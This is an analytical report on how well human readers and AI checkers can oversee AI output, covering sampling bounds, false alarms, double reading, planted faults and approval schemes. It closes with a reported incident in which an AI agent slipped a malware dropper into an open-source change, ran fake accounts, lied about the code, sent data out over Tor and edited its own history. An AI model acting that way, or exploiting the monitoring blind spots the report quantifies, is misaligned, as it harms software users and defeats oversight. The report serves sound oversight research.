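fault rate < 3 ÷ (n × h)

With 17,600 graphs and a hit rate of 70%, a year with no confirmed faults would put the fault rate below about 1 in 4,100. If only the 4,400 usable graphs count, the limit is about 1 in 1,030.

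The formula doesn't depend on how many outputs the model produces, so the team can learn as much about a billion responses as about a million from a random sample of 17,600. But the harm depends on the number of faults as well as their rate. If 1 in 4,100 of 2.5 billion daily messages led to a faulty response, there would be about 600,000 faulty responses a day, and the team could still read for a year without finding one.

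Sampling works much better for common problems than for rare ones. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that auditors question AI developers about randomly chosen work to see whether anyone on the team understands it. If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. These figures assume that auditors recognize every failure. If they recognize only 70% of failures, the chance in the 17-audit example falls to about 96%, and if they recognize only 30%, it falls to 73%.

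Rare faults take much more work to rule out. To show that fewer than one output in a million is faulty, readers who catch 70% of faults would need to check about 4.3 million graphs without finding one. At 1.5 hours per graph, that would take the team 243 years, or nearly 4,900 people one year.

### What the limit leaves out

The figure of 1 in 1,030 is weaker than it looks because the usable graphs are not a random sample of the model's behavior. They cover only what the method could explain, which may come from simpler computations. If faults tend to involve complicated reasoning, or the kind of attention pattern that graphs leave unexplained, they will be concentrated in the other three quarters. A clean result therefore limits the fault rate only among behavior that produces readable graphs.

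Selecting outputs that look suspicious causes a similar problem. Patel and colleagues had a language model annotate 1,000 graphs and pick out the 10 most interesting for people to review. Two of those were interesting. At 1.5 hours per graph, this saved nearly 1,500 hours of reading, and it is a sensible way to look for something unusual. But the formula can't be used with n = 1,000, because people checked only 10 graphs, and those 10 were not chosen at random. Bodkin and colleagues recommend using signs of risk to find rare failures while still choosing some audits at random, so that trends remain measurable.

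Even a random sample describes only the outputs it was drawn from, so last year's limit may no longer hold if the developer updates the model or a new group of customers starts using it. Random checks are also likely to miss a fault with a rare trigger. Suppose a model sabotages code only when it works on one kind of system, which comes up once in 10 million tasks. The chance that 17,600 random checks include even one such task is below 0.2%.

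The hit rate in the formula is also an average. For a kind of fault that readers catch only 10% of the time, as the weapon-parts inspectors did with some defects, the limit from 17,600 graphs is about 1 in 590. If a fault leaves no visible sign in a graph, the hit rate is zero, and the team can't set a limit however many graphs it reads.

### The false alarms

A sample can be clean even if readers flag some graphs, as long as investigation finds no real faults in them. If readers wrongly flag 5% of sound graphs, the team will have about 880 reports to investigate before it can call the year's sample clean. Every real fault the investigators mistakenly dismiss lowers the effective hit rate.

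The problem grows when a team tries to cover more. Suppose that readers check 100,000 items, of which 1 in 1,000 is faulty, with a 70% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate:

100 faulty items × 0.70 = 70 hits

99,900 sound items × 0.05 = 4,995 false alarms

The team ends up with 5,065 reports, and only 70 of them (1.4%) concern real faults, so investigators would go through about 72 reports for every fault they confirmed. At an assumed half hour per report, this would take about 2,500 hours, or nearly a tenth of the team's year. That would leave about 14 minutes to read each item.

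These rates are fairly generous to the readers, since they imply a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.2, compared with 1.4 for the weapon-parts inspectors. The aircraft inspectors who checked clips wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a similar rate, although their grader was a language model reading NLA text. It flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts (4%) as showing suspicion of a test, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. With so few transcripts, the true rate could easily be 1% or 10%.

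The table applies other rates to the same 100,000 items.

| Hit rate | False alarm rate | Faults caught | False alarms | Reports per fault caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5% | 70 | 4,995 | 72 |
| 30% | 5% | 30 | 4,995 | 168 |
| 85% | 35% | 85 | 34,965 | 412 |
| 70% | 0.5% | 70 | 500 | 8 |

The third row uses the weapon-parts inspectors' rates. At those rates, a team would catch 15 more faults than the readers in the first row but raise about 30,000 more false alarms. When faults are this rare, the false alarm rate determines almost the entire workload, so cutting that rate by nine-tenths saves far more investigation than any improvement in the hit rate could.

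Achieving the performance in the last row requires readers who are better at telling faulty items from sound ones, or clearer evidence for them to read. A stricter criterion alone would not be enough, because with the same sensitivity of 2.2, a reader who wrongly flagged only 0.5% of sound items would catch about 34% of the faults.

### Which inputs matter most?

The limit on the fault rate is proportional to the time per graph and inversely proportional to the number of readers, their hours and their hit rate. Doubling either the staff or the hit rate therefore halves the limit. Some of these inputs are more uncertain than others.

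| Change to the estimate | Fault rate that a clean year would rule out |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 4,100 |
| 4 or 8 hours of reading a day | 1 in 2,700 or 1 in 5,500 |
| 2 hours or 1 hour per graph | 1 in 3,100 or 1 in 6,200 |
| Hit rate of 30% or 85% | 1 in 1,800 or 1 in 5,000 |
| Only a quarter of graphs usable | 1 in 1,030 |
| Only a quarter usable, and a hit rate of 30% | 1 in 440 |
| 200 readers | 1 in 41,000 |
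| 10 minutes per graph, and a hit rate of 30% | 1 in 16,000 |

The share of usable graphs and the hit rate affect the result much more than working hours, which hardly matter. Together, these two inputs weaken the result by a factor of about nine, and they also have the least evidence behind them. The true hit rate may be closer to the 30% assumed earlier for open-ended reading than to 70%.

The last row suggests that a team might do better by reading faster. At ten minutes per graph, which Lindsey and colleagues consider enough to identify the key mechanisms, the team would read 158,400 graphs a year, nine times as many as at the slower pace. Skimming gives a tighter limit on the fault rate unless it cuts the hit rate to less than a ninth, from 70% to below 8%.

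This argument supports quick checks for obvious faults, such as a model claiming to have run tests in a session where it had no tools. It fails for faults that take an hour's work to see, because all nine skims would miss them. Skimming nine times as many graphs would also produce about nine times as many false alarms if the false alarm rate stayed the same.

Time pressure can also change readers' judgments. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on patent examiners whose promotions gave them less time per application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average.

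Hiring more people looks like the most dependable improvement, but for a team that wants to cover a fixed share of outputs, growth in volume soon cancels it. Naito treats the review load as the number of items multiplied by the time each one takes. If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling capacity delays the point at which reviewers fall behind by

ln 2 ÷ ln 1.3 ≈ 2.6 years

If the load grows 30% a year, growth offsets even a permanent 95% cut in 11.4 years. Naito's model is about institutions such as patent offices and courts, and its growth rates are assumptions. AI traffic can grow much faster. The developer traffic that Rijo describes rose by 40% in three months. At that pace it would double in about six months, and a company that had doubled its team would be back to its original coverage.

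### When code output doubled

Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. One company already has more AI output than people can review, but the visible damage has been less than the estimates above might suggest.

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes). The average active developer submitted 21 a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. Total volume grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

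| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Multiplying these shares by the growth in volume suggests that the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Yet the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. After an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to follow up with a bug fix than with a new feature.

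This is evidence against the view that quality must collapse when people review a smaller share of the work. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, the code may have needed less correction, or human review may never have prevented many of the faults that lead developers to undo a change. The study can't separate these explanations. He and colleagues read the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that their measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain.

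Applying the result to oversight of AI raises a further difficulty, because somebody has to notice that a change has gone wrong before developers undo it. Customers eventually complain about broken billing code, but there may be no complaints when a model hides its reasons or quietly weakens a safeguard. If fewer people look at the code, they find fewer of these faults, and the number of undone changes stays low even if many changes are faulty.

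The study also shows what reviewers did when they had more to read, which the capacity estimate does not. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the increase, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, since a reviewer can read carefully and approve without commenting. But reviewers handled most of the extra load with approvals that left no record of what they had checked, and a plan that only assigns each overseer more transcripts could easily have the same result.

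## Do second readers, planted faults and AI assistants raise the limit?

The capacity estimate assumed that one person reads each item. An organization could instead have two people read it, plant known faults among the real ones, or use an AI system to point out errors and choose what people see. Most of these measures help less than you would expect from simple arithmetic, because checkers tend to miss the same faults.

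### Two readers

If one reader catches 70% of faults and a second, independent reader catches 70% of the rest, only 9% get past both:

1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91

Now suppose that a fifth of the faults are invisible to everyone, perhaps because they leave no trace in the transcript. To catch 70% overall, each reader must catch 87.5% of the visible ones (0.7 ÷ 0.8). The pair then catches

0.8 × (1 − 0.125 × 0.125) ≈ 0.79

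A third reader would add about one percentage point, and no number of readers could get past 80%.

Results from breast screening are much closer to 79% than to 91%. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) covers 99,013 Dutch mammograms, each read by two radiologists who didn't know each other's verdict. The first readers found 616 cancers and the second readers found 82 more. Both missed another 168, nearly all of which were found in the two years before the next screening. By this count, first readers caught 71% of the cancers and pairs caught 81%. If the two readers' misses had been independent, pairs would have caught 92%. Some of the missed cancers may not have been visible at the time, or even present, like a fault that leaves no trace.

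Second readers also raised more false alarms for each cancer they found. They recalled 530 women without cancer and found 82 extra cancers, or 6.5 false alarms per cancer, compared with 3.8 for the first readers.

In another Dutch-style comparison, *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, a second reader raised the average hit rate only from 63.9% to 68.6%.

Independent readers would have reached 87%. Two of the eight radiologists in *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* specialized in breast imaging, and they made 25 of the 37 discoveries that came only from a second reader. The choice of second reader may therefore matter as much as having one.

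The second reader should also form a verdict before seeing the first reader's. According to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, second readers who don't know the first verdict call more women back for further tests and find more cancers than those who do. If a third reader then settles disagreements, many of the false alarms are removed and few cancers are missed.

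Giving the second reader only the items that the first was unsure about takes less work. This did not help when See tried it with the weapon-parts inspectors, although early observations had been promising. One likely reason is that the second inspector never sees the mistakes that the first was confident about. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants were confident in 34 of the 43 programs that still contained a hidden defect, so this plan would have sent only nine of them to a second reader.

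Double reading also halves the number of items a team can cover. The 20 readers in the capacity estimate could read 17,600 attribution graphs once or 8,800 twice. The limit they can set on the fault rate depends on the number of graphs multiplied by the hit rate:

17,600 × 0.70 = 12,320

8,800 × 0.91 ≈ 8,000

If a year of reading turned up no faults, single reading would rule out a fault rate above 1 in 4,100, while double reading would rule out only a rate above 1 in 2,700, even if the two readers were fully independent. A second reader is therefore more useful for checking a particular item that matters, such as a command that could delete a customer's data, than for estimating how common faults are.

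### Planted faults

An organization that plants faults knows where they are, so it can measure how often readers find them. Airports do this with Threat Image Projection, which adds pictures of guns or explosives to X-ray images of passengers' bags. Screeners who spot one learn immediately that it was planted, and those whose monthly scores fall too low must retrain. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, note that many countries require the system, but its performance data are classified.

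The assumed hit rate of 70% is one of the weakest inputs in the capacity estimate, and planting faults would replace it with a measured one. If the team planted a fault in one of every 20 graphs, readers would see 880 planted faults a year, enough to measure the hit rate to within about three percentage points. With only natural faults, at a rate of 1 in 1,000, they would see about 18 a year, and nobody would know how many they had missed.

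Planted faults might also counter the low-prevalence effect by making faults seem less rare. Becker and colleagues tested this with students who searched for a T or an O among similar letters. In one experiment, 81 students searched 150 ordinary displays, 30 of which contained a target, and also searched a block with 50 planted targets mixed in. Their hit rate on the ordinary displays was 68.7% without the planted targets and 74.4% with them, and false alarms stayed below 2%. Planted targets helped even when students got no feedback on them, which suggests that expecting more targets was enough.

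The benefit depended on what the experimenters planted. When one letter made up 80% of the planted letters, people found it 78.9% of the time, up from 70.5%. Their hit rate for the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. In another experiment, students got no better at finding a letter that was never planted. Eye tracking showed that they looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen planted most often. Similarly, planting invented test runs might help overseers find other invented test runs without helping them notice sabotage.

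*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016), an earlier and less encouraging study, compared planting with double reading at the same workload. In double reading, two people searched every image. With planting, one person searched each image and used the time saved to search extra images that always contained a target, which raised the share of images with targets from 4% to 44%. When the targets were fuzzy discs that resembled tumors, planting increased hits but nearly tripled false alarms, to about 20%. Sensitivity (d′) stayed about the same, and Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

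The two results can be reconciled because the studies used different comparisons and different targets. Becker and colleagues compared planting with no remedy, while Chen and Howe compared it with a second reader, so planting could help a lone reader and still be no better than adding another person. A T is easy to recognize once a person looks at it, but a fuzzy disc can look like part of the background. People who expect more targets may therefore find more Ts, but with discs they may just report more, whether or not a disc is there. Checking whether a session had a tool for running code is more like finding the T, while deciding whether a remark is "concerning" is more like judging the disc. When real faults are rare, three times as many false alarms mean almost three times as much investigation.

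Planting faults also takes up reading time. The 50 plants made up a quarter of the displays in that block of Becker's experiment, so a team that copied it would spend a quarter of its reading on faults it had inserted. One plant in every 20 items is enough to measure readers' performance, but neither study shows that this rate would keep them alert.

### Assistants that point out errors

In a 2008 trial summarized in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, one reader using software that marked suspicious areas on images found nearly as many cancers as two readers without it (87.2% versus 87.7%), but called back more patients for further tests (3.9% versus 3.4%).

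An assistant built on a language model can describe suspected faults in words. One early example was CriticGPT, a 2024 OpenAI model that wrote critiques of other models' output. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes showing such critiques to human raters, but warns that raters might always defer to a persuasive critique.

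Jain and colleagues tested several ways of combining people and AI to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models was factually accurate.

| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of several people | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging the sentences it was least sure about | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

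The AI judged each sentence 50 times, and the researchers measured its confidence by how often its answers agreed. People judged only the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, which made up 15% of the material. On those sentences, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%, so combining their judgments with the AI's improved overall accuracy.

However, going by the published percentages, the AI was wrong about roughly 236 sentences and was confident about roughly 125 of them, so more than half of its errors would never have reached a person. The same problem arose with See's second inspectors, although the AI's confidence was a good enough guide to produce some benefit.

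People also relied too much on the assistant when it displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence, but not when it showed only search results and quotations. As people gained practice, the search results and quotations stopped helping, and the assistance that pushed them toward an answer began to make them less accurate. An organization that tests an assistant on newcomers may therefore overestimate how much it will help them a few months later.

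An assistant can also lead people to stop looking for other faults. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reader alone catches 70% of faults and an assistant flags 80%. The reader accepts nine out of ten correct flags and searches as carefully as before for the faults the assistant missed. Together they catch

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86

A reader who only checks the assistant's flags catches 72% of the faults, barely more than the reader alone and fewer than the assistant alone. The studies here don't measure how much less people search for themselves when they have an assistant, so a trial should separately count the faults that the assistant missed.

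People also have to notice when the assistant is wrong. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 experts rated teaching videos and then saw an AI's ratings and reasons. The researchers had altered some ratings by at least two points on a five-point scale. Experts disagreed with 44% of the altered ratings and 10% of the AI's correct ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. They caught 29% of the smallest errors and 55% of the largest, even though the researchers had warned them that the assistant could be wrong.

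The same assistant found an error that all 12 experts had missed. A video about meiosis, a kind of cell division, placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. One expert remarked that they didn't know enough to judge the explanation. The assistant supplied knowledge that the experts could not have gained by watching the video more carefully.

### How independent are AI checkers?

Running an AI checker again takes little effort, but the checker tends to repeat its mistakes. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, gave an AI auditor 110 programs that passed the tests it could see but failed hidden ones. The auditor flagged 10.7% of them on one reading and 30.0% over eight readings. If the readings had been independent, eight would have flagged about 60%. The eight readings also flagged 16% of correct programs.

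Adding other models helped only partly. Between them, twenty readings by auditors from three model families flagged 48% of the faulty programs but also 36% of the correct ones, so d′, a measure of how well faulty programs were told apart from correct ones, fell from about 0.5 to 0.3. No auditor flagged the other 57 faulty programs. Two AI raters judged that the written specification did not determine what the program should do in 44 of these cases. If they were right, a person reading the same specification would probably have missed many of these faults too.

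AI reviewers of scientific papers also overlap in the criticisms they make. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists assess 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. On a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, the best AI reviewer scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer. About a quarter of the issues the AI reviewers raised were ones no human had mentioned. But pairs of AI reviewers overlapped on 21% of their criticisms, while pairs of human reviewers overlapped on 3%. Newer versions of the AI models have since come out, so the AI scores are probably out of date.

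A correlation shows how much such overlap costs. If two checkers each have a hit rate h, and r is the correlation between their hits, the share of faults that both miss is

(1 − h)² + r × h × (1 − h)

In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four AI models judged whether images offered as legal evidence were synthetic. The correlation between two models' correct answers was 0.66 to 0.84, compared with 0.26 to 0.34 between people and a model. If similar correlations applied to faults in transcripts, two AI checkers that each catch 70% of faults would together catch 75%, assuming a correlation of 0.75. A person and an AI with the same individual rates and a correlation of 0.3 would together catch 85%.

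A fixed computer program can be an even better partner for an AI. In another of Dong's tests, a program that checked data against its documentation flagged 92 of 140 faulty items, and the AI auditor flagged 65. Together they flagged 112, or 80%, just under the 82% expected if the two caught faults independently. A program that traced reported numbers to their source files caught all 49 reports that disagreed with their files, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong number appeared everywhere. The AI flagged 23 of those 25.

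### AI that chooses what people read

An AI system can also save reading time by discarding items before a person sees them. Patel and colleagues used a pipeline to pick 10 of 1,000 attribution graphs for people to read. It cost 3 to 6 cents for each heavily pruned graph and about 61 cents for a denser one, so annotating 1,000 graphs would cost about $30 to $610.

In one of the two graphs that people found interesting, the model added "Fork" to a sentence about a highway that "begins to follow the North". Features related to rivers were active although the sentence didn't mention water, so the model seems to have been preparing to name a river.

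Patel and colleagues do not report checking the other 990 graphs. About a fifth of those, or 200, would also have been interesting if the AI had chosen no better than chance, and none would if it had chosen perfectly. We can't tell from the two successes which is closer to the truth. Kwon (2026) makes the same complaint about AI code review in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, where stricter selection makes the remaining reports look more precise while the faults it dropped go unrecorded.

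One way to find out is to read a random sample of the rejected graphs. At 1.5 hours each, 100 graphs would take 150 hours. If none were interesting, the share of interesting graphs among the rejects would probably be below 3%, or about 30 graphs. The AI could still have found only two of 32 interesting graphs.

Another way is to include graphs with known contents and see whether they reach a person. Patel and colleagues did something similar for labeling. They used 100 prompts like the one about Dallas, in which the model should first identify a state or country. The pipeline found a group for that intermediate step in 97 graphs. People examined the other three and found that the pipeline had missed the relevant features in two, and that the third had none. This is good evidence about labeling simple graphs, but it doesn't test the later choice of which graphs to show people. On arithmetic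 prompts, the labels were too coarse to show structure researchers already knew about, so anyone choosing graphs by those labels could easily have missed it.

### Who checks the assistant?

If an AI assistant decides what counts as a fault, somebody has to check the assistant. A person who rechecks every verdict needs as much time as before. A second AI also needs checking, and it may share the first one's blind spots. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) raises the concern about shared blind spots when AI systems review AI-written code, but its data can't show how often the author and the reviewer both fail on the same code.

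Research on oversight has the same problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* finds that failed runs often contain evidence against the agent's mistake, and suggests that independent judges could use it. But the researchers relied on Claude to read the runs and identify this evidence. To check its work, they compared where Claude placed the start of each error with the decisive step that people had marked. Claude's placement was earlier in 37 of 88 runs. They consider this reasonable because an error can begin before the decisive step, but that also means the human labels can't fully settle whether Claude was right.

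Planted faults avoid this regress because the tester already knows where each fault is, so nobody needs another checker to score the result. An assistant can also take a much larger test than a person can. Reading 10,000 responses of 2,000 tokens would take a person about 1,000 hours, but an AI could check them all and repeat the test after every update. With 10,000 planted faults, the tester could measure the assistant's hit rate to within about one percentage point. A matching set of responses without faults would give the false alarm rate. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tests AI reviewers this way, with planted errors such as a reversed trend or a number in the abstract that contradicts the results.

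People still have to check the test itself, although that is a much smaller job. In the teaching-video study, Dong and colleagues discarded eight of their 34 altered ratings as invalid test items. Dong had the opposite problem when the AI auditor flagged real defects in supposedly clean items. Without a check, those correct flags would have counted as errors.

A large test also needs many different faults. Kwon's experiment used eight cases, each tested three times. One method of AI review found 22 of 24 planted defects and another found 14. The difference looked clear at first (p = 0.017), but it was not statistically significant once the analysis accounted for the repeated cases (p = 0.0625). Averages can also hide the kinds of fault that reviewers miss. In the small tests in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), AI reviewers caught anywhere from none to all of the planted bugs, depending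 on the kind. One program used the wrong method to calculate a rate, and in all five reviews the AI reviewers raised a different issue and declared the code correct.

The test covers only faults that somebody thought to plant, and an assistant that recognizes a test may behave differently in ordinary use. Faults inside a model are also much harder to plant. To test whether an assistant can find a hidden motive, researchers have to train a model to have one, as they did for the auditing game. If they built five such models and the assistant found the motive in four, its true hit rate could plausibly be from 28% to 99%.

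## Which oversight schemes can rest on human readers?

Even an organization with a well-tested AI assistant has to decide what its human readers should do. Four common schemes give them very different jobs.

| Scheme | What readers do | What the scheme needs from them |
|---|---|---|
| Audit before release | Experts follow up suspicious findings about a model | Work out whether each lead is real |
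| Inspection of every feature | Readers go through all the features inside a model, to show that nothing dangerous is there | Miss nothing |
| Reading a sample of live behavior | Readers check randomly chosen transcripts afterwards | Catch a known share of faults |
| Approval of each action | A user allows or refuses each step before the agent takes it | Catch a fault on the spot, perhaps after hundreds of harmless requests |

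The evidence best supports using human readers for audits. It also supports having them sample outputs to find common faults, and approve requests when there are few of them. It doesn't support having them inspect every feature to prove that a model is safe.

### Following up leads before a release

In an audit, software or an AI investigator brings experts suspicious passages, as in the browser game case, so the experts can work out what each one means without having to read everything. This suits human readers, who do much better when they know what kind of fault to look for and have time to test their suspicions.

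Screening also makes faults less rare. When 1 transcript in 1,000 is faulty, readers with a 70% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate make about 72 reports for every fault they catch. Suppose that screening raises the share of faulty transcripts to 1 in 10. Out of 100 leads, the same readers would report 7 of the 10 faulty ones and 4.5 of the 90 sound ones on average:

(7 + 4.5) ÷ 7 ≈ 1.6 reports per fault caught

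This leaves out the faults that screening discards.

Many interpretability researchers want to use readouts such as attribution graphs and NLA text to form hypotheses, which they then test with other methods. For instance, NLA text led researchers to the training examples that explained the unexpected replies in Russian. Those examples would have been in the data even if the text had been a confabulation. Because researchers test the readouts, they don't have to trust them, and a false lead only wastes some hours of work.

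An audit that finds nothing is much weaker evidence than a confirmed finding, because the screening may have missed the fault or the model may have suspected a test. A developer can delay a release because of a confirmed finding, but should be far more cautious about releasing a model because an audit found nothing.

### Looking at every feature

Human readers can show that nothing dangerous is inside a model only if they miss nothing serious. A team could read every label in a small dictionary within days, but labels can be wrong, features can fail to respond, and the dictionary doesn't capture everything the model computes.

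Harmless features can also combine into harmful behavior. A coding agent may need one feature for backups and another for deleting files, and only the two together would lead it to wipe out a customer's backups. A dictionary of 16,384 features contains about 134 million pairs:

16,384 × 16,383 ÷ 2 ≈ 134 million

At 50 seconds per pair, a team of 20 readers would need about 70 years to check every pair. In practice they would check only some, and to choose the right ones they would need a rough idea of which pairs are dangerous.

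Finding a feature labeled "deception" shows little about whether a model deceives its users, because a model that can follow a crime novel presumably represents deception somewhere.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, think it is misguided to try to explain a model through its small parts. They compare it to forecasting the weather by tracing every molecule in the air. The numbers that define an advanced model fill terabytes, while people want an explanation that fits in short-term memory, perhaps a paragraph of less than a kilobyte. That explanation would have to be more than a billion times smaller than the model. If such compression were possible, they argue, the model itself could probably be much smaller. A short explanation also leaves out unusual cases, where the risks often are.

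They support this with the field's track record. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, did one task, and the parts they identified did worse when the task's format changed slightly. In another DeepMind test, sparse autoencoders were worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

The argument is convincing against complete inspection, and it is consistent with Suzuki and Wang's proof that a complete explanation of a capable model has to be long. It is less convincing against using readouts as leads, because a hypothesis can be useful even if it leaves out nearly everything about the model. Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote in May 2025 that the returns from interpretability had been "roughly nonexistent". That claim now looks too strong, since researchers have used NLAs to find faulty training data, and NLAs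 have helped AI agents uncover a hidden motive.

They would rather work from the top down, finding patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty and then adjusting those patterns. Hendrycks has worked on this approach himself. People don't have to label millions of features this way, but someone still has to test whether the pattern called "honesty" correlates with honest behavior.

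### Reading a sample of live behavior

Sampling requires readers who catch a known share of faults that stays fairly steady for months. A team can then estimate an upper bound on how common faults are, but a year of attribution graphs in which readers found no faults would rule out only rates above roughly 1 in 4,100.

Reading a sample of conversations can't prevent harm in them, because they are already over. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person corrects or stops a single output, from systemic oversight, in which people look at patterns over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign the system. Sampling is useful for systemic oversight, but a company that says sampling protects each customer is claiming too much.

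Readers also need to know that nobody expects them to check everything. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had graded 82 test answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as concentrating on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses. The workshops didn't measure how many errors each approach caught. But readers who try to check everything in too little time end up skimming instead of checking a sample of known size, and the share of errors they catch is unknown.

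An organization should also make sure that its human readers do the reading themselves. An opinion piece by McClune (2026), *AI's human in the loop means you*, cites a 404 Media report that several contractors who read users' prompts and graded the answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. Planted faults would show how well the work was done, but not whether a person did it.

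### Approving each action

Approval's great advantage over sampling is that the reader can stop an action before it does harm. But the user has to judge each request while doing their own work, and approval fatigue may set in after many harmless requests.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who let an agent do the work get less practice at it, so they gradually lose the skill and awareness they need to notice mistakes. The argument goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an irony of automation that operators become less prepared to take over as systems become more capable.

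They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well and train on it. If tired users approve plans that sound confident and are easy to skim, training will favor such plans, which are harder to review properly.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi want developers to treat the overseer's needs as seriously as the agent's abilities. An agent might finish a sensible unit of work and present all the changes together, instead of interrupting the overseer at every step. Employers could enforce breaks, move people between tasks, and have them regularly do the work without AI. They could also make sure the person approving an action doesn't benefit from approving it.

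The evidence for individual proposals is uneven. In experiments by Becker and colleagues, planting targets helped people find more real ones. But another proposal, having people record their own judgment before they see the AI's, didn't help physicians who classified heart sounds. The evidence that using agents weakens people's skills is early and rests partly on users' own reports. To measure attention, a company could track whether reviewers spend less time on each request while approving just as many, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that people may change how they work to score well on the measure.

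One objection is that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize partway through a longer plan. They also consider the objection that better logs and explanations will solve the problem, and reply that these help but can't eliminate fatigue or give an unqualified reviewer the necessary skills. Both replies seem right, though neither shows that the redesigned agents would be safe to rely on.

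The simplest change is for the agent to ask for approval less often. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day and the user spends 30 seconds reading each one, for a total of 100 minutes. If only 10 of the actions could do lasting harm, the user could spend five minutes on each and finish in 50 minutes. The agent would carry out the rest within fixed limits, such as access to a single folder. This scheme depends on sorting the requests correctly, and a harmful script with a harmless name could easily be allowed to run without review.

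### A malicious change that people stopped

In July 2026, people outside a test stopped an AI agent from adding harmful code to public software. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing how well models could solve a cybersecurity challenge, and had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent running Claude Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the change.

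SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) describes how this happened. Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, warned the maintainer that the change contained a dropper, a program that installs malware. The agent altered the code and claimed that the malicious part was left over from private testing. A second account, also run by the agent, defended the first. Demir didn't know he was arguing with an AI and began to doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed he was right. The maintainer closed the request.

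Demir could catch this fault for several reasons. The harmful code was in the proposed change itself, so he didn't have to rely on the agent's description of it. A dropper is a known kind of fault, and running the code safely can show what it does. Nothing would enter the project until the maintainer accepted it, and the maintainer had the authority to reject it. If Demir had only kept reading the discussion, the two accounts might have talked him out of his suspicion.

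This was also a single decision about a change that could affect many users, which is quite different from approving an agent's two-hundredth command of the day. A hit rate can't be calculated from one case, because nobody knows how many similar attempts have gone unnoticed. AISI is now checking its past evaluations for such cases. It says that in several instances the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

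AISI itself caught the problem through general security monitoring. The unsanctioned activity began on July 25, but no system built to watch the evaluation was running. On July 28, the security software flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. As in an audit, people then investigated what the software had flagged. They read the agent's activity, found the malicious change, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

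A wider review found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Someone who read 10 runs chosen at random would have had about a 59% chance of seeing at least one of those 10, and would still have had to recognize the problem. After Demir challenged it, the agent also edited its earlier activity to look harmless, so someone who later read only the public page might have found less to object to. AISI is adding monitoring that can flag or block actions as they happen, and is tightening limits on internet access.

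### What the law asks for

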